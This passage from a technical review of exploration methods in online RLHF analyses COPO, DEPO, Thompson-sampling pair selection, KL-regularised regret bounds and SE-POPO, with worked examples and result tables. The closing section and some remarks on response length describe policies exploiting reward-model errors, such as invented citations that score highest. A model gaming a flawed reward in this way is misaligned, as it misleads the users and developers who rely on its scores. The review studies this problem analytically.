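The derivation assumes that a list of d known numbers, the feature vector φ, describes each prompt and response, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Fitting the weights to the comparisons gives an estimate, and a standard result gives a region around it that contains the true weights with high probability. An optimistic learner gives each policy the highest value that any weights in this region allow:

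estimated reward − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + ξ·√(fᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹f).

Here f is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, ξ sets the size of the region, and λ is a constant that keeps the inverse finite. The matrix Σ records how the responses in past comparisons differed. If raters have often compared long responses with short ones, the data already determine the weight on length, and a policy whose responses stand out only for their length gets a small bonus.

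Under these assumptions, the policy's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with B, the largest allowed size of the weights, and is about 150 when B is 5. Unlike VPO's bound, it does not grow exponentially with 1/β.

Bai and colleagues connect this bound to counts by considering the case where every response has its own feature. They state that the square-root term then equals the average of 1/√(N + λ) over the policy's responses, where N is how often each response appears in the data. But the two are equal only if the policy always gives the same response. If it splits its probability evenly between two responses that have each appeared once, the square-root term is 0.71 and the average is 1 (ignoring λ). The theorem therefore motivates the count bonus but does not strictly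 apply to it.

### Counting with coin flips

COPO estimates N with a coin-flip network, which earlier researchers developed for ordinary reinforcement learning. Each time a response appears in the data, COPO flips 20 virtual coins and records each result as +1 or −1. A small network learns to predict these flips from the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. Because the flips are random, the best prediction for a repeated response is the average of its flips.

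If a response has appeared once, the network can reproduce its flips exactly, and the mean of the squared predictions is 1. If it has appeared four times, the +1s and −1s partly cancel, and the mean square is about 1/4. For a response that has appeared N times, the mean square is about 1/N, and its square root gives the bonus, 1/√N. Similar responses have similar representations, so their flips also partly cancel, and they effectively share a count. But the training data don't determine the network's predictions for responses unlike any in the data, and the bonus matters most for those responses.

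The policy then minimises

the DPO loss − α·E_π[1/√(N + λ)].

The gradient of the second term is a REINFORCE update with the bonus as the reward, so it raises the probability of sampled responses with low counts the most. XPO instead makes familiar responses less likely.

### What COPO gained

Bai and colleagues used the same three-round setup as the SELM experiments and the same small reward model to rank the responses. The table shows COPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by its lead over online DPO in percentage points.

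| Starting model and data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 26.4% (+5.9) | 27.2% (+5.1) | 26.9% (+4.7) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.7% (+2.8) | 34.3% (+0.4) | 35.5% (+2.4) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one fifth of the data | 28.3% (+1.7) | 30.1% (+2.1) | 31.8% (+3.6) |

COPO also finished ahead of SELM in all three settings. With the full dataset, however, its lead over DPO was largest in the first round. Better exploration can't explain that lead, because in the first round both methods train on responses that the starting model wrote before any bonus applied. Some of the lead may come from a difference in training, since COPO trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), while the DPO and SELM baselines updated the whole model. Exploration is a more plausible explanation for the results with one fifth of the data, where the lead grew from round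 to round, as it should if the bonus improves the data each round collects. But the gains for Llama are within the 3 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues warned could come from changing the random seed.

The data collection allowed little exploration. The policy wrote one new response to each prompt at temperature 0, so it always chose the most probable next token. The bonus could therefore affect the data only by changing which token was most probable. The bonus may also have rewarded length. In the last round, Zephyr's average response grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters while its length-corrected win rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suggest that longer responses may be counted as new.

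A simpler way to explore, online DPO using the best of five samples, scored 34.1% with Llama, compared with 33.2% for ordinary online DPO and 35.5% for COPO. Replacing the small reward model with one of 8 billion parameters helped much more, raising COPO to 41.8% and SELM to 39.2%.

### Measuring coverage of differences

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026) introduces DEPO, a method that applies the confidence bound without converting it to counts. According to the paper, earlier bonuses rely on averages over the policy's own responses, which are hard to estimate from limited data. After a few unlucky labels, a policy can stop producing a promising kind of response before more data correct the mistake. DEPO instead measures how well past comparisons cover the difference between two responses.

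DEPO summarises each response as 512 numbers taken from the reference model's internal representations, and subtracts one summary from the other to get a vector ψ for the pair. It adds up

V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ

over all past pairs, where Σ now means a sum. The uncertainty about a new pair, b, is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

Suppose the only features are length and formality, and λ is 1. After 99 comparisons between responses that differed only in length, by one unit, V has the value 100 for length and 1 for formality. The square root is then 0.1 for a new pair that differs only in length, by one unit, and 1 for a pair that differs only in formality, by one unit. This is the 1/√N rule again, but with comparisons counted separately for each kind of difference.

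The bonus is the average of σ(implicit reward gap + b), an optimistic estimate of how often the policy's responses would beat those of a sampling policy. Without b, it is the same as the bonus in an earlier method called POPO. All the methods in the table ran for three rounds. The first two columns show win rates for a Llama-3-8B model, and the last two show the share of programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on its first attempt.

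| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Held-out training-style prompts | Easy programming problems | Medium programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 57.6% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 58.4% | 15.2% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 62.5% | 18.8% |

DEPO's comparisons also covered the feature space more evenly than those of the other methods, but it is less clear that the bonus, b, produced the gains. The implementation rescales b to keep its typical value at 0.02 in every round, so the bonus doesn't fade as data accumulate. To avoid extra sampling, it also computes b only on pairs already collected. For those pairs, b is a fixed number that affects training only by changing the slope of the sigmoid, and a value of 0.02 changes this slope by about 2% at most.

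The paper's theory also doesn't show a real improvement. Its standard bound on the total shortfall contains a term proportional to d·√T, where d is the number of features. If the comparisons always cover every direction to at least some degree γ, the paper replaces this term with one proportional to √(d·T/γ). But the paper also assumes that ψ has a length of at most 1, so the coverage over all d directions adds up to at most 1, and γ can't exceed 1/d. The new term is therefore never smaller than d·√T, apart from logarithmic factors.

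### Uncertainty that more labels would remove

One way to get more informative comparisons is to change what the policy writes. Another is to have the policy write many responses and choose which two to show a rater. The most useful pair depends on why the comparison's outcome is uncertain.

Suppose ten reward models predict how a rater will judge two pairs of responses. For one pair, all ten give each response a 50% chance of winning. For the other, five models give the first response a 90% chance and five give it 10%, so the average prediction is also 50%. If the ten models represent all the possibilities the data leave open, a label for the first pair provides no information about which models are right. A label for the second pair favors one group of models over the other by nine to one and provides about 0.53 bits of information.

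Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from noise that more data would not remove. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, recommends ranking cases by epistemic uncertainty when labels are expensive. It suggests that if most of the uncertainty is noise, measuring additional features of each case may help more than collecting extra labels. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that different selection methods will perform about equally well on very noisy data.

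A single reward model would predict 50% for both pairs, so its predictions don't distinguish them. The usual remedy is an ensemble, but its members may all extrapolate in the same way and so agree even where there are no data. Randomised priors make this less likely. Each member adds the output of a fixed network with random weights to that of a network that learns. The learned part compensates for the random part where there are data, so the members agree there, but elsewhere the random parts still make their predictions differ. Such an ensemble is an example of an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input, z, that selects one of many plausible reward functions.

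*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of ensemble with methods that estimate a probability distribution over a single model's weights. It scores them on accuracy and on how often they are confidently wrong. The size of the language model and its starting weights mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and the results suggest they would have done better with models already trained to score responses.

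### Double Thompson sampling with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested whether such estimates reduce the number of labels needed. They kept their language model, Gemini Nano, fixed. It wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and an algorithm chose two for comparison. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro acted as the rater. After every 32 labels, the researchers updated their own reward model, an ensemble of ten small networks. To keep these networks different, they penalised each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. For evaluation, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each new prompt, and the researchers kept the one the ensemble scored highest.

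They compared four ways of choosing the pair:

- Passive exploration takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favors responses with high scores.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a random member of the ensemble and takes its favorite response, then does the same with another random member. If the two favorites are the same, it draws again, up to 30 times.

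The last two can choose very differently. Suppose three members of an ensemble score four responses as follows.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| R | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| S | 1 | −1 | −3 |

Infomax compares R with S because the members' predicted chances that R wins range from 2% to 98%. But all three members rank both below P and Q, so the label won't help find the best response. Double Thompson sampling compares P with Q, the only two responses that any member ranks first.

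The results fit this example. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which finished best. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive exploration reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration did worse than double Thompson sampling at every temperature, which suggests that favoring high scores was not enough without uncertainty estimates. Two labels for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average, so choosing which pairs to label can help even when many labels are unreliable.

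This experiment couldn't show whether better labels also help when the policy changes. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) combined Thompson sampling and an epistemic reward model with online updates to the language model, and reported using labels more efficiently than existing methods.

### Updating the policy and choosing the pairs

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by a Google DeepMind team that includes several of the same researchers, applies the idea to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The team compared four training procedures, using 200,000 different training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgements acted as the rater, sampling each choice between responses from the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

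| Procedure | Who writes the responses for labelling | When the models change | Which pair gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | starting model | after all labels are in | two random samples |
| Periodic | latest policy | retrained from the start every 25,600 labels | two random samples |
| Online | current policy | after every 64 labels | two at random from sixteen |
| Information-directed | current policy | after every 64 labels | the most uncertain pair among sixteen |

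"Offline" here means only that no new labels are collected during training. The policy still trains on its own new samples, as in RLOO with a frozen reward model. The tenfold saving is therefore relative to on-policy training without new labels, not to DPO on a fixed dataset.

In the information-directed procedure, Gemma generates sixteen responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 members with randomised priors predicts the outcome of each comparison, and the rater labels the pair on which the members' predictions vary most. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the model's parameters and is used only to choose pairs. A separate part of the reward model gives the single score used to train the policy.

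One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The ensemble picked these pairs before it had learned from any labels, so its members differed only in their random weights. The ensemble could already distinguish rewording from a change in meaning because its input is the language model's internal representation.

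This selection rule is infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in the earlier experiment. It may work better here because the policy keeps improving, and once the policy stops producing poor responses, infomax can no longer waste labels on them.

### The constant that prevented collapse

The policy update is a form of REINFORCE. For a response Y compared with Y′, the reward is p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that Y is better. If p is 0.9, Y gets a reward of 0.4 and Y′ gets −0.4. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights rather than the original model.

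With these rewards alone, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Returning to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse, but both gave worse final results. Adding a small positive constant, ε, to every reward (an "affirmative nudge") let the policy keep improving without a lower learning rate. If ε were 0.05, the two rewards in the example would become 0.45 and −0.35.

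*Efficient Exploration at Scale* shows that the nudge works but does not explain why. A likely reason is that the two rewards cancel, so the original update, like DPO's, can let both responses lose probability to unsampled ones. During training, the team sampled each token from only the five most likely, so a less likely token could gain probability without appearing in the samples. The nudge makes both sampled responses more likely, which takes probability from the rest.

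The team also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online procedure. This agrees with experiments by Swamy and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, in which a separate reward model improved online training.

### How much did each change contribute?

The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with more than 200,000. The paper credits this tenfold reduction to both online updating and the choice of pairs with large gains, but it shows their separate effects only as curves, without numbers, so the reduction can't be attributed to either one alone.

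Comparing the online and information-directed procedures isolates the effect of pair selection fairly well, because both sample sixteen responses and update the policy in the same way. The information-directed procedure also has a larger scoring network, but the team found that a larger network did not help the other procedures.

The comparison between offline and online training is harder to interpret because the procedures differed in more than the freshness of their labels. The online procedures used the nudge and trained the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. Each update also included 64 extra prompts with no new labels. The offline procedure trained on two random samples per prompt. Comparison with the periodic procedure can't separate these effects at 20,000 labels either, because that procedure collects the same data as the offline one until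 its first refresh, after 25,600 labels.

The same simulator labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses, so the win rate measures how well the policy learned the simulator's preferences. It would not show whether the policy produces responses that the simulator rates highly but people don't. The reward model is also based on the Bradley–Terry model, which the simulated choices follow exactly but human choices may not.

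The paper also predicts that one million labels will do the work of one billion offline labels, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation from runs with no more than 200,000 labels. The team fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − ½·(n/a)^(−b)

to each procedure, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. Together, the two matches (20,000 with 200,000, and one million with one billion) imply that the number of offline labels needed grows roughly as the 2.2th power of the number needed by the new method. If the power were 1.8, the gain at one million labels would be about 230 times. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, every method's win rate levelled off, which they attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models.

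### Independent tests of pair selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection with the same number of labels. The active method first chose the prompts for which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The paper tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained using online DPO on labels from several reward models and from models in the GPT-5 family.

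Active selection seemed to make training more stable in some cases. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 with another. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. The random results varied greatly between runs, which suggests that a few runs collapsed and the others were fine. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

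These results are evidence against one common shortcut, but they provide little evidence about ensembles. High entropy can mean that a prompt has many good answers. A large difference in implicit reward means that the policy already ranks one response well above the other, so a label that confirms this ranking adds little. Oh and colleagues did not estimate epistemic uncertainty, and they acknowledge that other selection rules may behave differently.

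In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles more directly. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models and used an ensemble to choose two responses for a large language model to compare. They tried infomax, double Thompson sampling and two new rules meant to find pairs with a large difference in quality. One of the new rules, double reversed Thompson sampling, pairs the response that one random ensemble member scores highest with the response that another random member scores lowest. In the example with four responses, it would compare P or Q with R or S.

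Averaged over four sets of prompts, the two new rules did better than infomax, double Thompson sampling and random choice, both for the reward models trained on the resulting data and for the fine-tuned language models. They also matched or beat datasets built with fixed selection rules while using about a sixth of the labels. The most uncertain comparison was therefore not the most useful for training, perhaps because a clear contrast gives a cleaner signal, as the developers of Olmo 3 assumed when they paired a strong model's responses with a weak one's. But responses from 30 models differ far more in quality than sixteen samples from a single policy, so there may be few large differences to find when one policy writes all the candidates.

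## How much deliberate exploration is needed

Exploration bonuses have brought only small gains in experiments. One possible reason is that the KL penalty already makes a policy explore. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method with no bonus can improve at nearly the same rate as methods with one. The guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong, and a strong penalty also keeps training from changing the policy much. When the penalty is weak, ordinary sampling may still work, but that depends on what the starting model can already produce and which responses the judge compares.

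### How the KL penalty makes a policy explore

Theorists measure a learner's mistakes by its regret, the total shortfall of its policies over T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)],

where J is the average reward minus the KL penalty, π* is the policy with the highest J, and π_t is the learner's policy in round t. If the learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to T. In ordinary bandit problems, no method can guarantee growth slower than about √T.

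The gambler in the earlier example won once on machine A, lost once on machine B and never went back to B. Suppose the gambler now has a reference policy that plays each machine half the time, and incurs a KL penalty for departing from it. If β is 1 and the estimated rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, the best policy still plays B 27% of the time. The gambler will soon find out from these plays that B pays out, even without trying to learn about it.

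Wu and colleagues' method, greedy sampling, works the same way. In each round, the learner fits a reward function to all the labels so far and computes the best policy for it under the KL penalty. The method is greedy only in treating the fitted reward function as correct, because it still samples at random from the resulting policy.

The proof assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every policy the learner might choose then has the form π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. The factor exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does Z, which is the average of that factor over responses from π_ref. Therefore

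exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

With β = 1, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the best policy gives a response 10% of the time, the reference must give it at least 3.7% of the time, so sampling from the reference will already turn up any response the best policy gives often.

This explains why the learner doesn't get stuck. Its regret also grows slowly, because under a KL penalty small errors barely lower the objective. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference model gives each half the time, and β is 1. If the learner overestimates one of them by 0.2, it gives that response 55% of the time and its objective falls by 0.0050. If it overestimates by 0.1, the objective falls by 0.0012, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Without the penalty, a learner could put all its probability on a response that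 is 0.2 worse, and halving the error would only halve the possible loss.

After t labels, the typical error is proportional to 1/√t, so its square is proportional to 1/t. Summed over a million rounds, 1/√t adds up to about 2,000 and 1/t to about 14. Over T rounds, the second sum grows as log T, and so does the regret.

### From two-stage sampling to no bonus

This advantage of the KL penalty first appeared in a method that needs labels at only two stages. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, begin by collecting labels for responses from the reference policy and computing the best policy for the estimated reward. They then collect labels for that policy's responses and fit the reward again, using both sets. To get within ε of the best policy, the method needs roughly

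D²/β² + 1/(βε)

labels, leaving out constants and the size of the class of reward functions. D² measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between two reward functions' squared disagreement about a single response and their average squared disagreement about the reference's responses.

Poor coverage therefore adds to the number of labels needed for a given precision instead of multiplying it. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 1,000, while analyses that ignore the penalty give 1/ε², or 10,000. With β = 0.01, both figures are 10,000, so the advantage disappears. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general than the smaller of the two. Their method suits human raters, who can work in two large batches while training is paused.

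The assumption that D is small is strong. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes it by adding an optimistic bonus to the estimated reward. The method's regret grows roughly as (d/β)·log T, where d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a reward function that fits all earlier observations can still mispredict the reward of a new response. The analysis assumes that the learner observes rewards directly rather than through comparisons.

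Wu and colleagues then showed that regret can grow as slowly as log T with comparisons and no bonus. Omitting the bonus makes the computation much simpler, because estimating uncertainty for a large model takes a lot of computation. Their proof also covers preferences that no set of scores can represent, such as when judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling's regret was slightly higher than that of the optimistic methods but grew at about the same rate.

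### What happens when β is small

The regret bound for greedy sampling contains the factor exp(1/β), which comes from the limit on how far a policy can move from the reference. For the gambler, this factor means playing B only about once in 22,000 plays when β = 0.1, and about once in 10^43 plays when β = 0.01.

The table compares this factor with the one for optimism and with the lower bound for online DPO from the section on exploration bonuses.

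| β | Factor for greedy sampling, exp(1/β) | Factor for optimism, 1/β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | no result |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 10 | no result |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 20 | 6 |
| 0.01 | about 10^43 | 100 | 134,000 |

The two theorems are compatible, although one seems to prove that passive exploration works and the other that it fails. For any fixed β, greedy sampling's regret eventually grows only as log T, but as β shrinks, the learner may have to wait exponentially longer before this slow growth gives a meaningful bound. Neither theorem therefore provides a useful guarantee for passive exploration when β is small.

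The true figure could lie anywhere between 134,000 and 10^43. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor exp(1/β) is necessary, but some exponential factor probably is. In the two-response example behind the lower bound, if greedy sampling also resolved ties in favor of the reference, it too would draw both responses from the reference and learn nothing until the good one appeared. But the stated factor may be too small. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) traced the constants through Wu and colleagues' proof for the Bradley–Terry model and found a factor of (1/β)·exp(2/β), which is about 5 billion at β = 0.1.

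These values of β assume rewards between 0 and 1. If the rewards have a range of R, the factor becomes exp(R/β). Small values of β are common in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* cites 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range for InstructGPT.

Unlike ordinary online DPO, greedy sampling takes one response in each pair from the reference, as XPO does, so even a policy that has settled on a single answer is still compared with other answers. In the theory, this exploration adds no regret, because regret counts only the learned policy's responses. Greedy sampling also restricts rewards to a fixed range, while DPO's implicit rewards have no limit. In the earlier example where C took over, B became a thousand times less likely with β = 1. Greedy sampling could not choose that policy, because at that β it can't make any response more than 2.7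 times less likely.

The same theory implies that even online sampling is optional when the penalty is strong enough. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy learning from a fixed set of the reference model's responses needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, with a factor of (6/β)·exp(2/β + 1). That factor is about 120 at β = 1 and 80 billion at β = 0.1. The conditions where bonuses are provably unnecessary are therefore close to those where offline data would be enough.

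### Where the balance shifts

A bonus can also do harm by sending the learner to check responses that ordinary sampling would have covered anyway. Wang and colleagues prove a bound for greedy sampling that doesn't depend on the eluder dimension, d. It is better than the bound for optimism when

exp(2/β)·log T < d.

Over 5,000 rounds, this requires d to be above about 63 when β is 1, and above 4 billion when β is 0.1. Nobody knows d for a language model. It can be very large for a flexible class of reward functions, and a large d makes the guarantee for optimism weak too.

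They tested the tradeoff on an artificial problem with three prompts, three responses to each and five candidate reward functions, lowering the penalty strength β from 2 to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic method when the penalty was strong or moderate. As the penalty weakened, greedy sampling tended to stay on poor responses, and the optimistic method eventually overtook it. This confirms that a crossover exists, but the problem is too small to tell us much about the value of β at which it would occur in language models.

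The exponential wait comes from passive sampling, not from a weak penalty alone. For a bandit with K separate responses, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that the regret of optimistic exploration grows at most in proportion to K/β, apart from logarithmic factors. When the penalty is very weak, the regret no longer depends on β and is about √(KT). But K counts every possible response, so these bounds are useful for text only if learning about one response also tells us about many others.

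### When one response nearly always wins

Comparisons with the reference's responses become less informative as training succeeds, and can become almost uninformative when rewards have a wide range. Suppose the policy can write two responses with rewards of 8 and 9, while the reference's usual response has a reward of 0. In 10,000 comparisons with the reference's response, the response with a reward of 8 would lose about three times and the one with a reward of 9 about once, so it would take tens of thousands of labels to tell which is better. If the two were compared directly, the better one would win 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels would usually be enough to identify it.

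Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information lost in this way grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, R. This problem is separate from the exponential dependence on 1/β. A small β can make a good response too rare to sample. Even after the policy has found that response, a large R can make its labels uninformative. The two-stage method's label requirement therefore contains a factor of e^R. This factor doesn't appear in the bound for greedy sampling because that bound fixes the range at 1.

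Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove the exponential dependence on R by replacing the opponent as training goes on. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in stages:

1. The reference policy serves as the first opponent.
2. In each round of a stage, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the opponent, then updates the policy.
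3. At the end of the stage, a random mixture of the policies from that stage becomes the new opponent.

If the opponent is much worse than the best policy, the labels can show that the learner's policy wins most of the time, but not exactly how good it is. Winning that often means the policy is better than the opponent by at least a fixed amount. After about R stages, the opponent is good enough that comparisons with it can distinguish good responses from the best ones.

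SE-POPO also changes the bonus to favor policies that imply a high win rate against the opponent, rather than a high achievable reward as in XPO and its relatives. Because a win rate can't exceed 100%, assuming ever larger rewards adds little to the bonus. In the practical version, the bonus lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, much as XPO's bonus lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses.

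The number of labels in the guarantee grows as R^7/ε², which is polynomial in R but very large. If R is 10, R^7 is 10 million, while e^R is about 22,000. Ignoring other constants, R^7 becomes smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21. The proof also assumes that win probabilities are a linear function of known features, although an appendix extends it to more general cases. Unlike the guarantee for greedy sampling, this guarantee applies when β is close to zero.

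Chen and colleagues compared three rounds of SE-POPO with iterative DPO and XPO, all starting from a Llama-3-8B model. The same reward model provided the training labels and the win rates in the first two columns.

| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Average length of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
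| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

Chen and colleagues argue that tests using the same judge as training are the most relevant, because developers usually care about one set of preferences. On those tests, SE-POPO led DPO by about one point and XPO by less. Its four-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is about as large as the variation between random seeds that Xie and colleagues reported. The bonus may also have encouraged longer responses, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

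A separate test supports the argument about opponents more directly. It compared iterative DPO using two responses from the latest policy with iterative DPO using one from the latest policy and one from the reference. Win rates over the starting model were almost identical after two rounds, at 87.0% and 86.8% respectively, but were 91.2% and 89.4% after three. With the reference as the opponent, the distribution of rewards barely changed in the last round. The difference is still small, and the experiments by Shi and colleagues described earlier found no consistent advantage for either arrangement.

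### Which comparisons reduce the uncertainty that matters

Optimism can also fail if the learner is uncertain about one difference in reward but collects labels for another. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Gen Li and Yuling Yan, shows this with a prompt that has three responses, one good and two bad. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time. The learner uses VPO, draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, and has a calibration policy that gives the good response more than half the time.

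VPO favors reward functions under which some policy does much better than the calibration policy. Suppose there are one good response and two bad ones. If the first pair doesn't include the good response, the labels don't contradict a reward function that gives it zero and a bad response the maximum. The next policy therefore almost never produces the good response and keeps comparing the two bad ones, although the real uncertainty is how they compare with the good one. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy's reward stays at least ½ below the best for about 11,000 rounds. Sampling from the reference policy would have produced the good response almost immediately.

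Taking one response from the reference, as the theoretical versions of XPO and SELM do, avoids this problem but can make the labels uninformative. Li and Yan construct a prompt where the reference nearly always gives a worthless response. Two rare responses are far better, and one of them has a reward 2 points higher than the other. Both almost always beat the worthless response, so the labels don't show which of the two is better. This can last for about 11,000 rounds if the rewards have a range of 10 and the good responses are rare enough. The proof gives only a 1-in-64 chance of this and a shortfall of 0.01, so it shows that the exponential dependence exists, but not that it is usually severe.

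Their solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and to measure optimism relative to the latest policy. The previous policy improves along with the current one, and each label reduces the uncertainty that led the learner to change its policy. The regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small, and has no exponential dependence on R or 1/β. If the reference policy makes a much better response a million times less likely than a worse one, the bound rises only about fourfold at β = 0.1.

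The result covers a bandit in which every response has a separate reward. The bound grows with a power of the number of responses, so developers can't use it to predict how many labels a language model would need. The paper also reports no experiments. Still, together with SE-POPO, the result suggests that developers should be careful about always comparing new responses with ones from the reference policy. Ordinary online DPO already compares two responses from the same improving policy, which may be one reason exploration bonuses have added so little to it.

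### What the starting model must be able to write

Even a well-chosen set of comparisons can only include responses that have been generated. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi found that deliberate exploration can reduce the number of labels needed when coverage is poor, but that it still requires many samples. A better starting model reduces the number of samples needed, whichever exploration bonus is used.

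A related dispute is about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Yue and colleagues started it in 2025 by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yue's team found training often raised the share solved on the first attempt but left the share solved in many attempts unchanged or lower. This suggests that training mostly increased the probability of solutions the base model could already find. The loss of entropy described earlier could explain why some rare solutions disappear.

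Cai and colleagues obtained a similar result for ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems using GRPO, and the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They point out that problems that would require new methods are the most likely to contribute nothing to training, because GRPO makes no update when every solution in a group fails.

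They then added help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to find the limit of what the model being trained could do. They chose ten problems it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten it had not solved at all, and fine-tuned it on the stronger model's worked solutions to these. They then resumed GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models.

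This shows that a little outside data can take a model past its starting limits. The new methods came from a teacher, not from exploration, so the result still supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion about ordinary training. Outside data may not always be necessary, since the overtraining experiments described earlier also raised success over 256 attempts just by training on problems the model had failed.

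Other work from 2026 falls between the two sides. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mainly sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behavior near the limit of its ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) contrasts studies that find only existing abilities in trained models with others that report new combinations of skills.

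The two views are easier to reconcile if a new ability can consist of familiar steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a training group of eight samples would almost never include a success. If practice on easier problems raises the model's success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time without learning any new kind of step.

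The same calculation shows that a model can fail pass@256 on a problem it is able to solve. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. If training raised the chance to 1 in 100, the model would pass 92% of the time, although it might be using a method it already had.

In these tasks, a program scores every wrong solution zero, but in preference training, a judge who compares two poor answers still picks one. The policy can therefore improve in small steps before it ever produces a good answer, as long as it sometimes writes a slightly better answer and the judge can tell the difference.

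## What happens when exploration finds errors in the reward

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, but exploration produces responses unlike them. Some of these will be better than anything in the data, and others will be poor responses that the reward model scores too highly. The two can't be told apart by their scores alone, so more exploration can make the language model worse.

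### How the highest score can mark the worst response

Suppose 90% of a policy's responses are ordinary, with a true quality of 0, and 9.9% are good, with a true quality of 2. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. The other 0.1% cite sources that don't exist. Their true quality is −2, but the reward model, whose training data contained no invented sources, gives them a 3. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

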